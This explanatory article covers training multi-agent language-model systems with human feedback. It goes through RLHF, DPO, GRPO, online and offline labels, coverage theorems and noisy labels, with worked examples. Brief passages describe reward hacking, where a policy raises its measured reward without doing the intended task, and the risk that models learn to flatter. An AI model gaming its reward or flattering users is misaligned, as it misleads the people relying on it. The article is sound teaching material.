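# Training multi-agent language-model systems with human feedback: live user feedback and offline labels

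## How human judgements become a training signal, for one model and for several agents

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. Researchers first used it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries, and it became widely known with ChatGPT. It is one of several training stages in current commercial models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, places it after a stage in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

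Developers designed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for one model and a group of paid judges. A coding tool or support desk may now run several language models that pass work to one another, and its users judge that work all day through ratings, accepted drafts, corrections and irritated replies. These judgements might train the whole group of models, and might do so better than a dataset prepared beforehand, but there is much less evidence on this than on RLHF itself. Most systems that learn from live users train a single model, and most training of several agents together uses automatic rewards, such as whether code passes its tests.

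### From ranked answers to an updated model

The usual reference point is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built it with the help of 40 contractors chosen by a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them from about 13,000 examples. The result was the starting policy. A policy is the model in training, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output.

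The RLHF proper then ran in this order:

1. The model wrote several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked the outputs for each prompt. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs: two outputs for the same request, with a mark saying which is better.
3. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings, that is, a second model that predicts how people would score a new output.
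4. The policy wrote answers to 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifted the policy towards outputs with high scores.

In the last step, the reward model scores the outputs instead of a person, so the contractors' opinions affect the policy only through that model. On test prompts, labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

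The reward model gives each output *y* for a request *x* a single number, *r*. To connect that number to a choice between two outputs, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired contests:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If output A scores 2 and output B scores 1, the predicted chance that a judge picks A is σ(1), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction because only the difference counts, so a score of 2 does not by itself mean that an output is good. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the judge's actual choice. If the judge picked A, this loss is 0.31. If the judge picked B, it is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is larger. The scores don't distinguish between a hundred people who all waver and a group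 of 73 beginners who firmly prefer A and 27 experts who firmly prefer B.

The update in the last step carries a brake. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where π_θ is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the one have moved from those of the other. A large β keeps the policy near home. The reason for wanting it there is that the reward model has seen only outputs of a certain kind. Far from them its scores are guesses, and a policy that climbs those guesses ends in reward hacking: it raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Another remedy is to go back to the judges. Ouyang and colleagues point out that one can repeat the cycle, with new comparisons on the current best policy,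 though most of their own comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained models.

### DPO and GRPO

Two later methods each remove one component of this setup, and most of the experiments on human feedback and on agents use one of them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from the paper *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, and DPO starts from it. For a given reward, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turned around, this makes the reward equal to β times the logarithm of a ratio (the best policy's probability over the reference probability), plus a term that depends on the request alone. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*,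 show in their summary of the algebra, that extra term cancels as soon as one compares two outputs for the same request. So the policy's own probabilities can stand where Bradley-Terry has scores:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_c) - \beta\, h(y_r)\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *y_c* is the chosen output, *y_r* is the rejected one, and *h* measures how much more or less likely an output has become since training began. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so the expression in the brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one, the expression rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on the gap between the two values of *h*, so it can also fall when both outputs become less likely, if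 the rejected one does so faster. Lambert reports that this usually happens, and that the freed probability may go to outputs that are not in the data.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the scoring of new outputs. It removes a different part: the extra network, about as large as the policy, with which PPO estimates how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, replaces the estimate with an average over a group of outputs for the same request. Each output *i* gets an advantage,

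$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less. If one of four outputs earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantages are 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all four earn the same, there is nothing to learn from that request. The DeepSeekMath experiments concern a single model and mathematics problems, with 64 outputs per question and a reward model whose training data came from automatic checks of the answers, so they are no evidence about human judges.

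Neither DPO nor GRPO suits live user feedback very well, because DPO needs two outputs for each request and GRPO needs a whole group, while a user normally sees and reacts to only one. Developers can fit a reward model to these reactions and use it to score outputs the user did not see. They can also choose a loss that works with separate judgements of single outputs, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label for each.

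### What "online" and "offline" mean

Papers differ in what they mean by "online" and "offline" training. In *DeepSeekMath*, training is online if the outputs come from the current policy and offline if they come from the model that training began with. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same distinction. In *Q-Probe* (2024), training is online if one can get a verdict from the judge on any output to a training prompt, and offline if one has only the verdicts already in the dataset. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which studies replies to customer reviews, uses "online optimisation" to mean gathering feedback through direct interaction with users. The researchers avoided this because of the expense.

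Human feedback can differ in three separate ways. The outputs being judged may come from the current model, which makes them on-policy data, or from another source. (Lambert warns that people who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for outputs from the same family of models.) People may give their judgements during training or before it. The judges may be real users with a job to get done or people hired to judge. The last distinction blurs easily. In InstructGPT, most prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page, but contractors gave the judgements.

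Four common set-ups answer the questions differently.

| Set-up | Outputs from the current model? | People judging during training? | Judges are users at work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference pairs | No | No | Usually not |
| Fresh samples scored by a fixed reward model | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Logged user feedback, trained on later | No, from the version then in service | No | Yes |
| Continuous live loop | Yes, or one version behind | Yes | Yes |

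Training on fresh samples scored by a fixed reward model causes the most confusion. It counts as online training under the definitions in *DeepSeekMath* and *Q-Probe*, even though all the human judgements behind the reward model may be a year old. Logged feedback starts as live feedback from people using the deployed system, but by the time anyone trains on it, it has become a set of offline labels, meaning judgements collected beforehand that stay fixed while the model changes. Even in a live loop, feedback lags because users judge the deployed version while the developer is already changing the next one.

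*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another combination, in which training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes two outputs, a judge marks the better one, the pair joins the dataset, and the developer computes a new policy from everything collected so far. The outputs and judgements are both new, but the judge may be a paid person or a larger language model rather than a user. DPO can also run this way. For this reason, the survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) does not classify algorithms as online or offline, and treats the distinction as a property of the data and the feedback.

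The source of the outputs matters mainly because of coverage, meaning how well a dataset represents the behaviour one needs to evaluate. Fixed pairs carry no information about outputs that nobody sampled, and a policy changes during training until it writes things unlike anything in the pairs. Fresh samples from the current policy reflect those changes, and controlled comparisons mostly favour them. However, judges cannot reward a good approach that the model never tries. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that training on the model's own outputs is still limited by what the model produces.

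With several agents, whether feedback is online or offline depends on the current model of each agent. *Optimizing LLM-Based Multi-Agent System with Textual Feedback* (2025) is one of the few works to apply this distinction to a team, in this case agents that write software together. In the online setting, the agents solve each task with their latest instructions and get comments on that solution, while in the offline setting all the comments are on solutions they produced with their original instructions. The comments come from a critic in the test environment, not from users, and the method rewrites the agents' prompts without changing the models' weights, so the experiment is more useful for defining the two settings than for drawing conclusions about RLHF.

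### What a reward label costs and what it conveys

A reward label is the number or verdict attached to an output, a message or a whole run for use in training. Most RLHF data consists of pairwise choices, because people find it easier to spot the better of two answers than to write a good one. A choice shows which answer the labeller preferred, but not by how much. Even where labellers can mark eight degrees of preference, as in Anthropic's early work, developers have generally reduced the mark to a simple choice before training. Lambert estimates that a small six-week contract with a labelling firm costs roughly half a million dollars, and expects a good part of the early batches to be thrown away. Some products also show two answers to ordinary users and ask which they prefer. Lambert reproduces one such pair from ChatGPT in which the two answers are almost the same, which suggests that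 this feedback is noisy. For a team of agents, producing a second answer to compare means running the whole job again.

A rating, say from one to five, requires only one output and conveys the strength of the judgement, but people use scales differently. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, lists known biases that include a drift towards the middle of the scale and effects of the order in which items appear. It also includes a measurement on HelpSteer3, a dataset of choices, scores and written comments. The choices alone carried most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall preference, and the scores and comments added only a little. This test suits choices well because its target was itself a preference. According to the survey, the richer labels are likely to be worth collecting for narrower purposes, such as finding where a chain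 of reasoning went wrong.

Accept-or-reject feedback costs the developer almost nothing to collect, because users give it as they work, by clicking thumbs up or down or by keeping a suggestion. But it does not include the user's reason or an alternative output, and it is unclear how to interpret the lack of feedback from the many users who never click.

Edits convey far more because they show both what was wrong and what should replace it. The developer can train the model to imitate the corrected text, or form a preference pair with the correction as the chosen output and the original as the rejected one. However, editing takes up the user's working time.

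A customer's reply such as "no, I meant last year's invoice" contains a judgement, which a judge model, normally another language model, can turn into a number. A language model can also use a written comment to improve an answer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model receives its first answer together with a person's comment and produces several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the comment, and the model then trains on it. This only works if the model can understand the comment. On a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model followed the feedback correctly in 38.5% of cases and the smallest in 1%. Today's models are far better at this, but any judge model still adds its own errors to the user's. Behaviour without words is even harder to interpret, because a user who closes the tab may be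 satisfied or may have given up.

With live feedback such as accepted drafts, edits and replies, the person who judges the answer is always the person who asked, whereas paid labelling can split the two roles. Lambert mentions as an open question whether labellers should judge answers to their own prompts at all, because this may teach the model to flatter.

In the last form, a labeller marks every step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a reward model learns to do the same. *DeepSeekMath* uses such marks in GRPO by setting the advantage of each part of an output to the sum of the normalised step rewards that come after it, so different parts of one output can have different advantages. Step marks are the most laborious labels to collect from people, and a step marked correct may still not help reach a solution. In work with agents, the steps may be tool calls, which a program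 can sometimes check, for instance by looking at whether a call returned what it should.

### Three agents and one thumbs-down

A multi-agent system consists of several language-model agents that exchange messages to do a task. Each agent has its own role and sometimes its own weights. For example, a customer-support system might have three agents: a router that reads the customer's message and identifies the type of problem, a researcher that searches the help pages and the customer's account, and a writer that turns the findings into a reply.

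A customer complains that a shop has charged her card twice and asks for a refund. The router files the complaint under billing. The researcher finds one charge and one pending authorisation, which will lapse in a few days. The writer tells her, in two rather curt sentences, that there was no second charge. She clicks the thumbs-down and leaves.

What the developer now has is a trajectory (the full record of the run, with every message, tool call and result) and a single verdict. Leaving the tool results aside, the probability of the run is a product of three policies:

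$$p(m_1, m_2, y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{router}}(m_1 \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{researcher}}(m_2 \mid x, m_1)\;\pi_{\text{writer}}(y \mid x, m_1, m_2)$$

In ordinary RLHF, one model answers a prompt from a dataset, and the reward covers the whole answer. Nothing the model writes becomes the next prompt. In a multi-agent system, each agent's output is part of the next agent's input, and the customer's click applies to the combined result.

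Deciding which agent should change requires working out how much each agent or step contributed to the result. This problem is called credit assignment, and there are several methods for dividing a verdict. In this run, the tone of the reply may be at fault. But perhaps the researcher misread the account, in which case a friendlier tone would not have corrected the answer. Perhaps the router should have passed an angry customer to a human. The fault could also lie in the handoff between two agents, for example if the researcher reported when the authorisation would lapse and the writer left it out.

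The customer may have clicked even though nothing went wrong. The reply may be correct, and she may have wanted a refund that the shop does not owe her. She saw only the final message, not the search behind it, so she could not judge the researcher well. She may also have clicked to push the system towards paying out next time. That would be strategic feedback, a judgement given to steer the trained model rather than to report the judge's true opinion, and in the log it looks the same as an honest complaint. There is also no second reply to compare with the first, so the developer cannot tell from the click whether a better answer was available.

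Finally, a verdict can become outdated when another agent changes. If the developer retrains the router next week but not the writer, the writer's policy stays the same, but it will receive different notes. The old thumbs-down refers to a reply it wrote from notes that the new router might never send.

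## Theory of fixed preference labels for several agents

The customer in the refund example gave one verdict on one run. Most theory about learning from preferences with several agents assumes much better data, with pairs of complete runs collected in advance and a separate preference for each agent. Even then, a dataset of any size may not be enough to identify good policies if it lacks certain combinations of behaviour.

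The usual formulation of this problem dates from 2024 and is called preference-based multi-agent reinforcement learning. The agents play a Markov game. In each state, every agent picks an action and receives its own reward, and the combined actions determine the probabilities of the next state. The learner never observes the rewards. It has a fixed dataset in which each entry contains two trajectories and, for each agent, one bit indicating which trajectory that agent prefers. The bits follow the Bradley-Terry model, with an agent's total reward over a trajectory as the score.

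The agents' interests may conflict, so there may be no set of policies that suits them all best. The goal is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The Nash gap measures how far a set of policies π is from that goal:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\sum_i\Big[\max_{\pi_i'}V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)\Big]$$

Here *V_i* is agent *i*'s expected total reward and π_{-i} is the policies of all the other agents. Each term is the most that one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. A gap of zero means the policies are in equilibrium, but an equilibrium can still be a poor outcome for every agent.

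### Why data on the equilibrium alone is not enough

The theory distinguishes three levels of coverage:

- Single-policy coverage means that the dataset represents what happens when all agents follow the equilibrium.
- Unilateral coverage adds the runs in which one agent does something else and all the others keep to the equilibrium.
- Uniform coverage means that the dataset represents everything the agents might do together.

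If three agents each choose once among ten actions, and each agent plays a single action in the equilibrium, these levels require 1, 28 and 1,000 combinations of actions.

The first theorem shows that, for any learning method, there is a game and a dataset with single-policy coverage on which the method's policies have a Nash gap of at least 0.5. More labels of the same kind do not help. Two small games show why. In both, agent 1 chooses a1 or a2, agent 2 chooses b1 or b2, and each entry gives agent 1's reward followed by agent 2's.

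| Actions | Game one | Game two |
|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| a1, b2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| a2, b1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| a2, b2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In game one, the only equilibrium is (a1, b1), where either agent would reduce its own payoff from 1 to 0 by switching alone. The pair (a2, b2) gives the same payoffs but is unstable, because agent 1 could switch to a1 and get 2. The reverse holds in game two, where (a2, b2) is the only equilibrium.

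Now suppose the dataset compares only (a1, b1) with (a2, b2). It covers the equilibrium of both games, but both agents earn 1 from either pair. Each agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either pair in both games, and even a million labels could not tell the games apart. Randomizing does not solve the problem. If agent 1 plays a1 with probability *p*, it could gain 1 − *p* by switching in game one and *p* by switching in game two. These gains add up to 1, so the gap is at least 0.5 in one of the games, and the learner can do no better than set *p* = 0.5.

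Agent 1's labels comparing (a1, b1) with (a2, b1), where only agent 1's action differs, would distinguish the two games. Agent 1 prefers the first pair about 73% of the time in game one and about 27% in game two, so a few dozen labels are enough. Agent 2's labels would not help, because agent 2 receives 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second in both games.

### Why lone deviations are enough

The second theorem is positive: with unilateral coverage, a method exists whose Nash gap shrinks as the dataset grows. It works in three steps.

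1. Fit each agent's rewards to its preference bits, and keep every reward function that is reasonably consistent with them.
2. For each possible set of policies, make a low estimate of what each agent earns by following its policy and a high estimate of what it could earn by deviating.
3. Output the set of policies with the smallest total difference between the two estimates.

The estimated gap errs on the high side, so the true gap of the chosen policies is very probably no larger. The method also picks the smallest estimate, which cannot exceed the estimate for the equilibrium. That last estimate depends only on the equilibrium and the lone deviations from it, so the data need not cover anything else. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is

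$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\max_{i,\,\pi_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\,\pi^*_{-i}}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(C_P\,u_P(s_h,a_h)+C_r\,u_r(s_h,a_h)\big)\Big]$$

The expectation is over runs in which agent *i* may follow any policy and the other agents play the equilibrium π*. The terms *u_P* and *u_r* are large where the data provide little information about the next state or the reward. The factors *C_P* and *C_r* grow with the run length *H* and the number of features that describe a situation.

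The third step is the impractical one because it requires searching through all sets of policies. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to partly corrupted labels and notes that computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general games of this kind.

Checking for unilateral coverage is also circular, because the condition refers to the equilibrium that the data are meant to help find. Chen and Zhang (2026) point this out in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* and replace the unknown equilibrium with a known reference policy for each agent. For the support desk, the references could be the three deployed policies. The dataset would then need runs in which the router tries something new while the researcher and the writer behave as before, and similar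 runs for the other two agents. A developer could plan to collect these runs and check that the dataset contains them.

Chen and Zhang penalise each agent for moving away from its reference policy, so the result is an equilibrium of the penalised game, not the original one. Their error bound contains the factor exp(η*m*), where *m* is the number of agents and 1/η is the weight of the penalty. With η = 1, the factor is about 20 for three agents and 22,000 for ten. The proof assumes numerical rewards and a single round in which all agents act at once, whereas the agents of a support desk act in turn.

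### When all agents share one reward

The support desk's agents should all share one goal, and the customer's click can serve as their common score. If one planner controls all of them, it can treat the team as a single agent whose action is the combination of all the agents' actions. This makes the data coverage requirement much easier to meet. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that single-agent tasks often need only single-policy coverage, while finding a Nash equilibrium also requires data on cases where one agent alone deviates from it.

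The two-by-two games depended on a payoff of (2, 0), where agent 1 gains and agent 2 loses. This cannot happen when the agents share a reward. The planner can then choose the best combination for which there is good evidence, and if the data cover the best combination overall, no combination outside the data can be better. The result is also a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise the shared reward above its maximum by changing alone. Preference labels give only differences in reward, so the comparisons must also connect the best combination to the alternatives.

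Joint planning matters here as much as the shared reward. Suppose a team of two agents earns a reward of 2 for the actions (a1, b1), 1 for (a2, b2) and 0 otherwise. At (a2, b2), either agent would reduce the reward to 0 by changing its action alone, although they would raise it to 2 by changing together. A developer who retrains one agent at a time could therefore get stuck at (a2, b2).

### Tests in particle worlds and a kitchen

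Since the method in the second theorem is impractical, the researchers behind it tested a simpler one. They fitted a reward model to the preferences, and a second model, π_b, that imitates the behaviour in the dataset. They then trained the agents to maximise

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[\,r(s_h,a_h)+\beta\log\pi_b(a_h\mid s_h)\,\big]$$

where *r* adds up the agents' predicted rewards, after scaling. If an action is rare in the data, its logarithm is strongly negative, so the agents learn to avoid it.

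The other addition smooths the reward over time. Each label covers a whole run, so a reward model can predict the label well while assigning all the reward to the last step, which gives the agents little guidance on earlier steps. To prevent this, the researchers penalised differences in predicted reward between neighbouring steps.

The tests used three particle environments, in which simple agents move around a plane, and a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two agents prepare and serve dishes. In Spread, the agents must occupy separate landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's destination and must communicate it. In Tag, a group chases a prey whose policy is frozen. A program, rather than people, generated the preference labels by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the true scores.

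The datasets were the same size but mixed four kinds of run: all agents expert, all but one expert, all weaker, and all random. The table gives average scores, and higher is better.

| Dataset | Expert : one weaker : all weaker : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
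| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |

The comparison closest to the theory is between Mix-Expert and Mix-Unilateral in Overcooked. Changing a quarter of the dataset from expert runs to runs with one weaker agent raised the score from 35 to 222, though results varied widely between training runs. The same change made no difference in Spread or Reference. In Tag, which requires precise movement, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

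These results fit the coverage theorems but are weak evidence for them. In all four environments the trained agents work as a team, and the method adds their rewards together, so a shared-reward planner might in principle need only expert runs. A simpler explanation for the failure of Pure-Expert is that two expert runs have nearly the same score, so labels comparing them are close to random and give the reward model little to learn from. In Reference, the researchers found that a reward model trained only on expert runs gave no informative signal. Runs with one weaker agent may help mainly because their scores differ enough from those of expert runs to make the labels informative.

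In Overcooked, the method scored 0 without the penalty on unfamiliar actions and 239 with the penalty at β = 10. Removing smoothing lowered the score in Reference from −18.9 to −21.9 but raised it in Tag from 28.9 to 30.8. The method scaled badly to more agents. With seven agents in Spread, the trained agents scored −25.5 each on Mix-Unilateral data, worse than the −23.6 scored by agents moving at random.

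### Learning without a separate reward phase

DPO trains a single model on preference pairs without a reward model. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, do something similar for a team with one shared reward. Their method learns a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect if the team takes joint action *a* in state *s*. If *V*(*s*) is the corresponding value of a state, then the reward for one step is

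$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

where *s'* is the next state and γ discounts the future. This expression can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the preference labels train *Q* directly. The team's *Q* is a weighted sum of one value per agent. Each agent then learns to imitate its own actions in the dataset, with more weight on those that belonged to a good joint action.

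Bui and colleagues tested this on battles from the video game StarCraft II and on simulated robots whose parts act as separate agents. No human preference datasets existed for such tasks, so they generated labels either with a rule that marked the run from the better of two datasets as preferred or, for StarCraft, by having GPT-4o compare descriptions of two runs. With rule-based labels, O-MAPL won 74% of games on one StarCraft map and 93% on another, against 64% and 49% for a method that first learned a reward and then a policy. On the second map, however, imitating the preferred runs won 89%, so the two-phase method was a weak baseline there. A variant that also skips the reward phase but gives all agents equal weight came within a few percentage points of O-MAPL on both maps. GPT-4o's labels led to better results than the rule-based labels in 18 of 19 StarCraft tasks.

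Bui and colleagues prove that the separately trained policies are together optimal for the weighted imitation objective, but only among teams whose agents choose independently. If half the good runs in a dataset use (a1, b1) and half use (a2, b2), each agent learns to pick each of its two actions half the time. The agents then choose mismatched actions in half of all runs, even though no run in the dataset was mismatched. A team of language models is less prone to such mismatches when its agents work in sequence, because the writer reads the router's choice before it acts.

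### How far this carries over to language models

The positive theorem assumes a linear game, in which rewards and next-state probabilities are weighted sums of a known list of features. Nobody has such a list for conversations. A writing agent's unilateral deviations include every reply it might produce, so no dataset contains them all. Any coverage has to come from the model generalising from one reply to another, which the theorem does not address. The theorem also assumes a separate binary preference label for each agent, but the customer gives one click for all three.

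In the particle worlds and Overcooked, the agents choose among a few moves, and the labels come from the same formula that the reward model assumes. Any real group of judges would match that formula less closely. The labels for O-MAPL came from a rule or from GPT-4o, so they do not test human judgement either. None of these experiments trained a language model.

The negative theorem carries over more easily. A guarantee for all multi-agent systems would also have to hold for two-by-two games, where equilibrium data cannot provide one. But the theorem only describes the worst case. A pretrained language model has knowledge from outside the dataset and may correctly predict what an untested combination would do.

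### Pessimism offline, optimism online

Learning from fixed (offline) data requires the opposite approach to uncertainty from learning from fresh (online) data. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) identify the main difficulties of each setting for reinforcement learning in general. An online learner has to balance trying new things against using what already works. An offline learner's dataset may cover too little and may come from policies unlike the one it is meant to learn.

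Suppose we estimate from the data that reply A is worth 0.6 ± 0.05 and reply B is worth 0.7 ± 0.4. An optimistic learner judges each reply by the top of its range, so it tries B, which might be worth 1.1. If B turns out badly, the next labels will correct the estimate. A pessimistic learner judges by the bottom of the range, so it chooses A, whose lower bound is 0.55 compared with 0.3 for B. Pessimism is safer offline because no later label will reveal a mistake about B before deployment. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, optimism without new data produces policies that confidently choose poorly supported actions. However, a pessimistic learner may reject the better reply, since B's true value could be higher than A's.

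Both rules need an estimate of uncertainty, which is very hard to obtain for a large language model. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid the need for one. They fit the reward function by minimising

$$\ell(r,D)-s\,\alpha\,J^{*}(r)$$

where ℓ is the usual loss on the preference data *D*, *J**(*r*) is the highest value that any policy could achieve if *r* were the true reward, after the KL penalty, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Online, *s* is +1, which favours reward functions that promise a lot. Offline, *s* is −1, which favours cautious ones. Like DPO, the method can train the policy directly. It improved results on text summaries and science questions, but these experiments trained a single model.

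With several agents, the offline rule uses optimism as well as pessimism. The method behind the second coverage theorem combines a pessimistic estimate of what an agent earns by following its policy with an optimistic estimate of what it could earn by deviating, because both choices increase the estimated gap between the two.

Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) prove in *Beyond Pessimism* that a KL penalty towards a reference policy can replace explicit pessimism in two-player games with opposed interests. The error falls in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* data points, whereas earlier pessimistic methods guaranteed only 1/√*n*. The dataset still needs unilateral coverage. In their intended application to language models, the two players write competing answers to the same prompt, so the result is relevant to aligning one model, not a team that shares a task.

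### Asking for preferences during play

With online queries, agents could collect the missing lone deviations themselves. The theory of this for several agents is recent and concerns abstract games.

In *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026), each player compares two of its own actions per round while the other players' actions stay fixed. The player learns only which action is preferred, and this answer may be wrong with a fixed probability below one half. Barakat proves that the players' actions converge to the set of Nash equilibria if a single hidden function rises whenever any player switches to an action it prefers and falls whenever a player switches to one it likes less. A team with one shared reward meets this condition. The result does not apply directly to text, because the actions are points in a continuous space. A support desk would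 also have to run each job twice, with one agent's behaviour changed, and have someone compare the outcomes.

Some goals cannot be achieved with such comparisons. Learning theory usually measures an agent's regret, which is how much more it would have earned by using the best single action throughout. Barakat constructs two games with identical preferences in which the same sequence of play has no regret in one and steadily growing regret in the other. The players cannot tell which game they are in from any number of pure comparisons. Pure Nash equilibria, in which no player randomises, do not have this problem, because they depend only on which action each player prefers.

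Noisy judges can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. If people choose the better option 51% of the time in one comparison and 95% in another, we can tell that the options differ more in the second. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, use rankings with this kind of noise and prove that learning is impossible in several settings where the rankings are too consistent. They also distinguish between judges who rank options by their value in the current round, as a one-off customer would, and those who rank them by their average value so far, as a regular user might.

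With one-off customers, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero if the value of each option may change arbitrarily from round to round, but this is possible if the values change slowly enough overall. That condition is unnecessary with regular users who rank every option each time and whose rankings are noisy enough. When all players in a repeated game use these algorithms, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be correlated and no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. This is a weaker goal than a Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues also applied their algorithms to routing requests among language models, which is much like the task of the support desk's router, but this leaves open how to train the system's other models.

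## Theory and tests of wrong and strategic labels

The theorems on coverage assume that labels are honest and depart from the true reward only as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The thumbs-down in the refund example could break that assumption if the customer hit the wrong button, marks down every reply that refuses a refund whether or not the refusal is correct, or clicked strategically. More data can make up for occasional slips, but not for a dislike of refusals that many customers share. The damage from deliberate misreporting depends on how the developer combines the labels. Nearly all the research on these problems concerns a single model and labels collected in advance.

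### Random error

Suppose that random errors flip 20% of binary labels, regardless of their content. If we count a vote for output A as +1 and a vote for output B as −1, an honest +1 is recorded as +1 in 80% of cases and as −1 in 20%, so its average value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Every average in the dataset is also multiplied by 0.6. If 75% of honest votes favour A, the honest average is 0.5 and the noisy one is 0.3. The noisy average still favours A, but it is harder to distinguish from random scatter. This scatter is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels for the same confidence.

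| Labels flipped | Signal left | Labels needed for the same confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times as many |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times as many |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a matching result for preference training. With a flip rate of ε, their bound on the policy's shortfall in reward grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.67 at 20%. Since the bound also falls with the square root of the number of labels, 2.8 times as many labels would cancel the increase. Their method replaces the DPO loss *L* with

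$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label as given})-\varepsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the ordinary loss on a pair is 0.31 for the correct label and 1.31 for the wrong one. At a flip rate of 20%, the new loss is −0.02 when the label is correct and 1.65 when it is flipped. The average, weighted 80 to 20, is again 0.31, so the flips no longer bias the training. The proof assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, that the policy has a simple log-linear form, and that the starting model covers the relevant outputs well. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune the flip rate by cross-validation.

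This correction treats all labels alike, but newer methods try to identify the wrong ones. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) derives a limit on how well this can work for datasets with one label per comparison. Suppose we know the true scores of both outputs and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. If the scores differ by *d*, even the best test misjudges whether the label is flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a difference of 1. Finding every flip among 10,000 comparisons would require score differences of about 9, at which honest judges agree 99.99% of the time.

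Luo and colleagues therefore try to correct only flipped labels that conflict strongly with the model's preferences. Their method gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A comparison keeps its full weight if the model's preference matches the label or conflicts with it only mildly. The weight falls as the conflict grows, and at 0 the method trains on the reversed label. They fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of labels flipped. Its win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped data.

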